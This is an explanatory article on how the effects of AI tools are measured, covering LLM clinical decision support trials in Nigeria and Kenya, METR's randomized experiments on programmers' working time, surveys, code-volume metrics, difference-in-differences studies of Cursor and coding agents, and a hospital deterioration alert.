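The study covered 660 visits between January and May 2025. In the first weeks a software error showed physicians the original plan first every time, so the researchers used only the 491 later visits for the physicians' ratings, and the main results rest on about 450 of these. After reading the LLM's advice, health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of plans, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. Whether these changes improved the plans depends on the measure:

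| Measure | Basis for the judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers' opinion | Their experience of using the advice | The LLM helped them provide better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic physicians' ratings (59 selected patients) | Both plans, the on-site physician's notes and test results | Plans with an error fell from 63% to 48% |
| On-site physicians' ratings (450 patients) | Their own examination and test results | Plans with an error went from 64% to 63%, no clear change |
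| Laboratory tests | Whether planned treatment matched the results for three conditions | Mismatches went from 7.4% to 7.0%, no clear change |

The health workers' opinion is the weakest of these measures. They reported an error in the LLM's advice at only 0.5% of visits, but in an exit survey, 10 of 18 agreed that the advice had contained errors. Reporting an error during a visit meant writing an explanation, which may have discouraged them. Users can also be wrong about how much a tool helps them. Programmers, for example, have misjudged their own speed with AI.

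The on-site physicians found an error in nearly two-thirds of the original plans, so the LLM had plenty to correct. The confidence interval for its effect on the share of plans with an error runs from a decrease of about four percentage points to an increase of two. With the LLM, physicians found fewer plans with missing medication (36% against 38%) and missing care instructions (39% against 41%), but more tests that were unlikely to be useful (10 per 100 patients against eight). The most harmful plans may have become slightly rarer, which would matter a great deal to a few patients, but the evidence is weak.

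The laboratory results were mixed as well. After seeing the LLM's advice, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests for patients who did not have malaria and one for a patient who did. In that case, the LLM had advised confirming malaria before treating it, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. Health workers also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, with one positive result in each group. Of the 49 patients who turned out to have anaemia, health workers planned to test four before the advice and five after it. The physicians ordered the test for only four of the 49, so their judgement is not a perfect standard either.

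### What a reviewer of written notes can see

The academic physicians reviewed patients whose original plan the on-site physician had rated as especially harmful, or whose two plans had received very different ratings. Their result therefore cannot be generalised to all 660 visits, but both groups judged the same 59 patients, so their judgements can be compared. The on-site physicians found errors in 93% of these patients' original plans and 90% of the revised ones. When asked which plan would do less harm, the academics clearly favoured the revised plans, but the on-site physicians did not. The size of this disagreement is uncertain because there were so few patients.

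Reviews of written notes can favour AI because reviewers reward a complete and consistent record. Suppose a patient has a cough and has been losing weight for three months, but the health worker never asks about weight. The note records a cough, a chest infection and an antibiotic. An LLM reading the note suggests adding the dose, warning signs and a date for a return visit. A reviewer would rate the new version higher. A physician who asked about weight would suspect tuberculosis and consider both versions wrong.

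Abaluck and colleagues checked how far missing information explained their results by asking the LLM for new advice based on the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. Its suggestions about tests moved closer to the physician's decisions, but those about prescriptions barely changed, so missing information was only part of the problem. In the original study, 53% of the LLM's suggestions would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have taken it further away. The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the good ones.

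Gaps in the notes cannot fully explain the academics' preference either, because the academics also had the on-site physician's notes and the test results. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about high blood pressure. The LLM often led health workers to do more about it, even though the researchers' instructions to the LLM described it as a low priority. The academics gave more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have judged the long-term risk better, but the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them. Only a study that followed patients for years could show which group was right.

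### Fewer rated errors at Penda

A much larger study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), also relied on reviews of notes. It evaluated AI Consult, the tool that the later Penda trial tested, at 15 of Penda's clinics. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which made the underlying model, paid for the research, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Half the clinicians at each clinic, chosen at random, had access to the tool. The abstract gives 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579.

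A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. They scored the patient history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. During the main study period, the clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They also made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, the largest difference.

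Two physicians who rated the same note often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, so it is unlikely to have produced this one. A shared preference among the raters, such as for fuller notes, could have produced it. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the AI and 490 without it.

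Penda also gave clinicians a reason to clear the software's red alerts by tracking how often each of them finished a visit with one unresolved and telling them how they ranked among their colleagues. The share of such visits fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software ran without showing its alerts. Clinicians could resolve an alert by changing the treatment, but because the LLM read only the record, adding a missing detail would sometimes have been enough.

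Ratings of the notes by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the AI, while the physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer. One LLM's criticism had shaped the notes that another LLM then graded, and Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference could be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

Reviewers can reach different conclusions about the same advice if they ask different questions about it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version of the tool. The LLM's advice on managing the patient agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the LLM made an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8% of visits. Of these 115 recommendations, 67 ended up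 in the final notes. However, in 118 visits the revised notes fully removed a risk contained in the clinician's first notes. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, a follow-up review found that the harmful advice had not injured any patients.

### Why outcomes did not follow the ratings

Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the 2025 study's AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. The later randomized trial had much better follow-up and showed the same pattern. Notes were rated better with AI, but there was no clear difference in treatment failure.

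One possible explanation is that care did improve, but by too little to affect outcomes measurably. Judging by the figures in the 2025 study, raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the AI and 49% with it. In the later trial, treatment failed for only about 2% of patients, so most such errors evidently cause no failure within two weeks. If every treatment failure resulted from such an error, and the AI prevented 13% of errors, dangerous and trivial alike, failures would fall by 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.75%. By the sample-size formula used earlier, with its allowance for clustering, a trial would need about 69,000 patients per group to detect this reliably, about 15 times as many as the later trial had.

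This calculation is rough, and the AI would have a larger effect if it were especially good at preventing dangerous errors. But the calculated total is about 139,000 patients, and Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told NPR (2026) that a trial would need that many to detect a meaningful difference. Some benefits, such as strokes avoided by treating high blood pressure, would also take longer than two weeks to appear.

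The other explanation is that the ratings reflected documentation more than care. The biggest improvement was in history-taking, and a rater cannot tell whether a clinician never asked a question or just didn't write down the answer. If treatment had improved as much as the notes, we might expect prescribing to improve too. In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in how often officers prescribed malaria drugs incorrectly or started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. But both comparisons involved few patients and could have missed a real improvement. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient (interval 4 to 25 cents), which fuller notes alone would not explain.

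Most plausibly, the AI changed some treatment, but less than the ratings suggest. The Nigerian study supports this, because the physicians who had examined the patients noticed only slightly fewer omissions.

What patients do after a visit can also be a misleading measure of care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients prescribed an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of patients prescribed only appropriate medicines. Patients may have been more satisfied when they left with a medicine, whether or not they needed it. By this measure, a tool that stopped unnecessary prescriptions could appear to make care worse.

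### When a substitute can be trusted

A substitute measure can predict an outcome well and still be misleading about whether a treatment improves that outcome. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs such as encainide and flecainide to people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed the beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared these two drugs with a placebo in 1,498 patients whose extra beats had already decreased when they tried a drug. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs reduced the extra beats, but they could also provoke fatal heart rhythms.

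The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed criteria in 1989 for deciding when a substitute can replace an outcome. In plain words, they are:

1. The treatment changes the substitute.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The substitute predicts the outcome.
4. Among patients with the same value of the substitute, those who had the treatment and those who did not have the same risk of the outcome.

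In symbols, the fourth criterion is:

P(outcome | substitute, treatment) = P(outcome | substitute)

The criterion requires that the treatment affect the outcome only through the substitute measure. The heart drugs failed it because they also affected survival in another way.

Ratings of clinical notes can also fail it. In the following invented example, patients with good notes have a lower risk of treatment failure, and the AI raises the share of good notes from 50% to 70%. The figures are treatment failures among 10,000 patients.

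| Invented example | Without AI | AI improves notes and care | AI improves only notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good notes | 50 of 5,000 (1.0%) | 70 of 7,000 (1.0%) | 110 of 7,000 (1.6%) |
| Poor notes | 150 of 5,000 (3.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| All patients | 200 (2.0%) | 160 (1.6%) | 200 (2.0%) |

In the last column, 2,000 patients have better notes but the same care as before, so their risk is still 3%. They add 60 failures to the group with good notes, which raises its failure rate from 1.0% to 1.6%. That breaks the fourth criterion, because a good note indicates a different risk of failure with the AI than without it. A reviewer who saw only the notes would find the same improvement in both AI columns.

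The criteria are hard to apply. The second requires a trial large enough to show an effect on the outcome itself, which is what researchers hoped to avoid by using a substitute. The Penda trial did not show such an effect, so it does not settle whether ratings of notes are a valid substitute. Statisticians have since developed another approach, which checks across many trials whether those with larger effects on the substitute also had larger effects on the outcome. Too few trials of LLMs in clinics have measured both ratings of notes and outcomes for this approach to be reliable.

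## Randomized experiments on programmers' working time

Programmers start a new task every few hours, so researchers can randomly decide for each task whether the programmer may use AI. Even a small group of programmers therefore yields many comparisons, whereas each patient in a healthcare trial has one consultation, either with AI or without it. The experiments usually compare working time, which is only a process measure because it doesn't show how good the resulting software is.

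### The early-2025 experiment

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomized experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025, when AI coding tools were much weaker than they are now. The 16 participants had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with two of Anthropic's Claude models.

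Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off. Economists predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

The raw difference was 34%, because chance had given the AI group slightly harder tasks. METR corrected for this with the developers' forecasts:

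log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and e^β is the ratio of working time with AI allowed to working time without it, for tasks with the same forecast. A 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so the result could not influence the forecasts.

The 19% slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use AI. In the screen recordings that METR analysed, developers used no AI on 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it on three of the 54 tasks where it was forbidden. Both deviations make the two groups of tasks more alike, so they are unlikely to have caused the slowdown.

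Earlier experiments had found gains. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, with a wide confidence interval. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) summarises three company trials with 4,867 developers, in which those with AI completed about 26% more tasks. The second result is harder to interpret because the trials counted pull requests, and developers with AI may split the same work into more of them. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before randomizing.

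The setting probably explains much of the slowdown. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers had a deep knowledge of them that the AI lacked. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Inexperience with the tools is a weaker explanation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* pointed to the one participant then known to have more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor, who had worked faster with AI, and quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who thought the experiment mainly showed how long the tools take to learn. But a second participant, who had been slower with AI, later told METR that they also had over 100 hours of experience. With both included, the estimated speed-up for experienced users falls from about 25% to roughly zero.

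### What the developers misjudged

The developers timed their own work well. On tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown with AI was 24% by their self-reported times and 25% by the recordings' length. They also forecast fairly well which tasks would take longest. But they misjudged how long their work would have taken without AI. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took them about 119 minutes with it, and they believed it would have taken about 149 without it. Nobody did the same task both ways, so they could not check that belief.

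The programmers may have mistaken ease for speed. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% kept using Cursor after the experiment. Their satisfaction may reflect a real benefit, but it was not a reliable measure of time saved. The same caution applies to reports from Nigerian health workers that an LLM had improved their care in 95% of visits.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

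In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, including agents, which can carry out a whole programming task from a description. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks in total. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but warned that they were unreliable.

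| | Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. Bowley (2026) objected in *METR's developer productivity research* to online posts that presented the −18% as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR called the data "only very weak evidence" of how much the effect had changed.

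The biggest problem was that more developers refused to take part, because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Those who refused presumably gain a lot from it. Suppose AI saves half of all developers 40% of their time and the other half 5%, for an average of 22.5%. If the first half refuses to take part, the experiment will measure a saving of 5%.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had kept tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If a developer had two tasks like that and eight others that took two hours either way, AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20. But if the developer submitted only the other eight, the experiment would show no effect.

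Both problems leave the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submitted, but those tasks no longer represent the developers' work, so the estimate is too low for the work as a whole. This conclusion assumes that people can tell where AI helps them most, which the first experiment gives some reason to doubt. TFD (2026) checked the assumption against METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI cut working time by about 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. This only weakly supports METR's interpretation, because TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a large difference. TFD also estimated that the overall speed-up would rise from 6% to about 20% if half of the relevant work was missing and resembled the work on which AI had helped most. TFD deliberately chose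 assumptions that favour a high figure, and no analysis of the submitted tasks can show how much AI would have helped with the others.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Lower pay gives developers less reason to work without a useful tool, so the cut probably pushed the estimate down further. It also makes the two experiments harder to compare, because the developers who returned at the lower rate may differ from those who did not. The change from +19% to −18% therefore cannot be attributed to better tools alone.

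Other problems arose after randomization and affect the comparison itself. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks without AI would be unusually short, and AI would look less helpful than it was.

Agents also made time difficult to record. Suppose a developer spends five minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then checks the result for 15. The task took an hour but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. AI will look slow if developers record the hour, but it may look too fast if they record the 20 minutes and leave out time lost switching between tasks. The direction of this bias is unknown. Some participants also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed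 with and without AI, so tasks that took the same time might not have produced comparable work.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

### When nobody will work without the tool

After the first experiment, one participant had already said that they would probably not join another, because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Once a tool is part of normal work, the people still willing to work without it are no longer typical users. An organisation that wants a baseline therefore needs to gather it before the tool spreads, for example by recording working times, defects and failures for some months. If it introduces the tool in stages, it can also choose at random who gets it first and use those still waiting as a control group.

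Becker and colleagues raise the possibility that programmers' unaided skills will decline as they rely on AI, which would make current baselines outdated. An experiment in a few years might then find a large benefit from AI partly because programmers had become slower without it.

METR has proposed several alternatives. More people might follow the rules in shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but it would deter even more of the keenest AI users and give less precise results. METR could also set everyone the same task, study records of ordinary work, improve its questionnaires or test what agents can do alone.

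*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment that METR piloted in November 2026, in which nobody had to give up AI. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered a single task and compared only the two models, so it cannot show how much either adds to a person working without AI.

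Another approach is to examine a company's internal evidence, as METR did for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports METR's conclusions.

### Asking people how much they gain

Surveys are cheap to run and need no control group. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with it, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Both can be true because a researcher who builds a chart of their data in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, even if the chart hardly matters to the project.

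Like the developers in 2025, the respondents had to estimate how their work would have gone without AI. Looking back, they put the gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR had measured a slowdown around that time in a different group of people. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgements, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect finished work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

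### Counting lines of code

Companies record lines of code automatically, and the count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure measures quantity, not quality.

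Thomas Kwa of METR tried to calculate what the eightfold rise implies for a researcher's total output. Kwa's simplest model combines code with everything else a researcher does:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. Kwa set it at a half, based on what colleagues and others found reasonable. If the amount of code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. A share of 30% would lower the factor to 8^0.3, or about 1.9.

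The model also treats a new line of code as equal in value to an old one. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote 47% more code for the same amount of forecast work when they could use AI, although this could be due to chance. Kwa's analysis of ten of those developers gives a ratio between 1.2 and 2.6. At the central value of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold rise would equal about 4.4 times as much old code, and Kwa's more cautious model would then put the gain in total output at about twofold. People may also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate is still about 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

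Extra code can also be delayed before it reaches users. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same bottleneck at firms that had adopted coding agents.

### Defects, security and maintenance

METR's 2025 figures included the time developers spent on corrections after a colleague's review. This averaged 15 minutes with AI and nine without, a difference that could be due to chance. The figures left out everything that happened after a project accepted the code, such as outages, security flaws that attackers later found, and the hours other programmers spent changing it.

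In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to change. First, 76 programmers added a feature to a web application, 39 of them with AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each programmer in a second group one of these versions to extend without AI. Among the 75 who finished, those who received AI-assisted code took about as long as the others, and the quality of their work did not differ significantly.

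This is weak evidence that AI does no harm to maintenance. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but only a 17% chance of detecting a difference of one-fifth. Most of the programmers who used AI in the first phase did so because they preferred to, so they may have differed from the others in skill. Two-thirds of the 225 people due to take part in the second phase never submitted a working solution, and anyone who gave up because the code was too confusing is missing from the results. The tools also date from late 2024, before agents were common.

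Experiments on defects and security have had mixed results. Borg and colleagues describe one at ANZ Bank in which about 100 people solved programming exercises 42% faster with an AI assistant and made fewer errors. But in a study of 47 people by Perry and colleagues, cited in *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024), those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Both studies used AI that is now several generations old.

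None of these experiments measured outages or breaches, and one that did would have to be far larger. Suppose that 5% of software changes cause a failure and that AI raises this to 6%. By the sample-size formula used for the medical trials:

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.01² ≈ 8,200 changes per group

The real number would be higher, because changes by the same developer tend to be similar. METR's second experiment had little more than 800 tasks. Large companies have records of enough changes, but their teams have usually decided for themselves whether to use AI.

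## Comparing adopters with non-adopters when nothing was randomized

When teams decide for themselves whether to use AI, researchers can compare how much adopters' results changed with how much similar non-adopters' results changed over the same period. They need only records from before and after adoption, so they can study hundreds of software projects or thousands of patients without asking anyone to give up a tool. But whatever led a team to adopt AI may also have affected its results.

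### How difference-in-differences works

Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from another:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Suppose that teams completed 100 tasks a month before they adopted an AI tool and 140 afterwards, while teams without the tool went from 100 to 115:

effect = (140 − 100) − (115 − 100) = 25

A before-and-after comparison would attribute all 40 extra tasks to the tool. Difference-in-differences assumes that the adopters would have gained 15 without the tool, so its estimate of the counterfactual is 115. The groups don't have to start at the same level. If the adopters had always completed 50 more tasks a month than the non-adopters, that gap would be present both before and after adoption and would cancel out.

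The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the AI, an assumption known as parallel trends. If the adopting teams were already growing quickly and would have reached 130 tasks without the tool, its true effect is 10, but the formula still gives 25.

Researchers can check this assumption only indirectly. In a pre-trend test, they estimate the "effect" of the tool in the months before adoption, when it should be zero. If adopters were already improving faster than non-adopters, something other than the tool was causing the difference. But the test can miss a real divergence when the data are noisy, and it can't detect a change that coincides with adoption, as when a team buys the tool in the same month it hires three engineers. Researchers also try to make the assumption more plausible by matching each adopter with non-adopters that had a similar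 history.

Whether two trends are parallel can depend on whether change is measured in absolute or percentage terms. If adopters start at 200 tasks and non-adopters at 100, and both would grow by 15% without the tool, then adopters gain 30 tasks and non-adopters gain 15 even if the tool does nothing. The formula would still give an effect of 15 tasks. Researchers who expect both groups to grow by the same percentage therefore compare logarithms, which turn equal percentage changes into equal differences.

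### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Cursor, the AI code editor that developers mostly used in METR's first experiment. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for files that store a project's instructions for Cursor, and took the date of a project's first such file as its date of adoption. They removed projects with fewer than ten stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. This left 806 adopters, most of which started between August 2024 and March 2025.

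To find a comparison group, the study estimated each project's probability of adopting Cursor from its age and its monthly activity, such as pull requests, releases and active users. It then matched each adopter with up to three projects that had a similar probability, used the same programming language and never visibly adopted Cursor. This gave 1,380 controls.

Because projects adopted Cursor in different months, a single "before" and "after" would not work. The researchers instead predicted what each adopter would have done without it:

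log Y(0) = project's usual level + effect of the month + adjustment for size, age and activity

They fitted this model only to months in which a project had not adopted Cursor, then subtracted its predictions from the adopters' actual results. For example, if a project usually adds 1,000 lines of code a month and all projects slowed by 10% that month, the model predicts 900 lines. If the project added 1,800, the estimated effect is a doubling.

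The adopters added 281% more lines of code than predicted in the first month and 48% more in the second, with no clear gain after that. Averaged over the whole period, they added 29% more lines than predicted, and the number of commits (saved sets of changes) did not clearly rise.

The other effects lasted. Static-analysis warnings, which flag possible faults found by inspecting code without running it, rose by 30%. Code complexity, a score for how hard the code is for a person to follow, rose by 42%. The published standard errors imply intervals of about 18% to 44% for warnings and 27% to 57% for complexity. The paper's discussion gives the rise in complexity as 25%, which conflicts with its results. All the measures passed the pre-trend test.

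He and colleagues considered two reasons why the extra output faded. The first is that complicated code is slower to change. In their data, projects with more complexity and more warnings later added fewer lines, but they estimate that cancelling the gain from Cursor would take a roughly threefold increase in complexity, far more than the 42% increase they observed. The second, which they think highly plausible, is that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor instructions. This fits the second explanation, but people also tend to edit such files when they are busy with a project, so the higher output may have led to the editing.

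### Autonomous coding agents

Later tools, called agents, can write a whole change and submit it as a pull request. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied projects that began accepting work from agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. The researchers dated adoption from the first pull request they could attribute to an agent, using clues such as the author's account name. They separated projects with no sign of having used an AI code editor earlier (401 adopters and 606 controls) from those that had used one (117 adopters and 73 controls).

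| Change after adopting agents | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% (+23% to +51%) | +3% (−14% to +23%) |
| Lines added | +77% (+44% to +116%) | −6% (−35% to +36%) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% (+7% to +29%) | +19% (−5% to +49%) |
| Code complexity | +35% (+20% to +51%) | +43% (+14% to +79%) |

The intervals in brackets are calculated from the published standard errors. Output rose only in projects where agents were the first visible AI tool, and it stayed higher there for at least six months. Complexity rose both in those projects and in projects with an earlier AI editor. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that warnings also rose regardless of earlier AI use, but the data for projects with an earlier AI editor are compatible with no change.

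The paper interprets the difference in output as diminishing returns, because projects that had used an AI editor earlier had already gained most of what AI could offer. That is plausible, but the two groups differ in other ways. The median project with earlier AI editor use had 423 stars, compared with 68 for the others. Popular projects may review changes more strictly, which could also affect their output.

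Two problems make the estimates less reliable. The researchers counted a project as an adopter only if it went on to receive at least ten pull requests from agents. Adopters therefore had to stay active after adoption, while controls could become inactive, which probably inflates the estimated gain in output. Also, two months before the first use of an agent, complexity was already significantly higher than predicted in projects that had used an AI editor earlier, and an agent cannot have caused that difference. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences "concerning", although they found too few of them to indicate a sustained trend.

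### Hidden users and warnings that are not failures

A configuration file shows that somebody set up Cursor, but not how much the project used it. Developers can also use Cursor without saving such a file, so some of the controls may have used it too. This usually shrinks the estimate. If Cursor raises a measure by 30 points and a fifth of the controls also use it, the controls rise by six points and the estimate falls to 24.

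Other AI tools complicate the comparison further. He and colleagues found traces of them, most often GitHub Copilot, in 382 of the 806 projects that adopted Cursor, and many programmers use chatbots that leave no trace. The study therefore estimates the effect of adding Cursor to existing ways of working, which included other AI. The effects were stronger among projects with no visible sign of other tools.

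Dating adoption by when a file was added also exaggerates the first month's gain. Adding the file is a commit, so every adopter was active in the month it adopted, while a control might have been idle. When the researchers kept only months with at least one commit, and then only months with at least ten, the pattern remained but the effects were smaller. Developers may also set up a new tool because they are about to start a large piece of work. They would then have written more code that month anyway, which a pre-trend test could not detect.

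Neither study counted outages or faults that users noticed. Warnings and complexity are substitute measures, and many warnings are false alarms. Both are also totals for a whole project, so they tend to rise as code is added, even if each line is as good as before. In a separate analysis that accounted for the amount of code and its growth rate, He and colleagues found no clear effect of Cursor on warnings. Complexity was still 9% higher, which is much less than 42% but is better evidence that the AI-assisted code itself differed.

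Whether the extra complexity matters depends on who maintains the code. The score measures how hard code is for people to read, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it may unfairly penalise code that a machine can easily check. In the randomized experiment by Borg and colleagues, programmers extended AI-assisted code about as quickly as other code, though the study was too small to rule out a modest slowdown. Coding tools have improved greatly since 2025, so these effects may not hold for current tools.

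### An alert that calls the rapid response team

Hospitals record every death, so a comparison without randomization can measure deaths directly instead of using a substitute. In July 2026, Thomas Nahass and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* of an early-warning system at 11 New Jersey hospitals. The system uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score in Epic's widely used patient-record software. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, reports that 23.1% of such patients died in hospital before the rollout and 18.6% afterwards. The odds of death, adjusted for differences in risk, were 18% lower after the rollout.

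Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, describes how the alert works:

1. Every 15 minutes, the software recalculates each patient's score from 31 items in the record, including vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments.
2. If the score passes 60, the software sends a message to the phones of the rapid response team, a group of critical care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards.
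3. The software holds back the message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or a sepsis alert in the past six hours.

The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and 18% after adjustment, so adjustment removed about a quarter of the apparent benefit. Patients after the rollout were evidently somewhat less ill, at least by the measures in their records. An 18% fall in the odds would still be a large benefit, since it would take a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, or one death fewer for every 30 high-risk patients.

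A comparison of the same hospitals before and after the alerts were introduced cannot prove that the alerts reduced deaths, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" it. The hospitals made other improvements in the same years. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a 2024 notice from a nursing leaders' organisation, lists a sepsis alert and a new process for reviewing deaths alongside the deterioration score. The hospitals were also moving to Epic's record system. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, testing of the alert began in February 2023, and the group expected to finish the move in October 2024.

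Another problem is that the score determines who counts as a high-risk patient. Suppose 1,000 patients score above 60 and 231 of them die, a death rate of 23.1%. After the rollout, nurses trained on the system measure vital signs more often and catch more brief abnormalities, so another 300 patients with milder illness score above 60, and 11 of them die. The death rate falls to 242 in 1,300, or 18.6%, although nobody has been saved. Adjusting for risk should remove part of this effect. Deaths among all admitted patients would be a useful check, because they don't depend on who scores above 60.

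### Separating the score from the staff response

After the rollout, the share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not significantly increase. The extra calls are the most obvious way the alert could have saved lives, but they are unlikely to explain the whole drop in deaths. There were about 12 extra calls per 100 high-risk stays and, after adjustment, about 3.3 fewer deaths. If the calls alone were responsible, every four extra calls would have prevented about one death, which would be remarkable in a group where fewer than one in four patients died. Some of the benefit may have come from teams arriving earlier for patients they would have seen anyway, and some of the drop may have had causes other than the system.

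RWJBarnabas Health attributes the benefit to a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the patient record and messages to the teams. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, said the benefit "was not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". The study therefore cannot show whether the hospitals needed this score. A simpler score, or a rule that made it easier for nurses to call the team, might have worked just as well.

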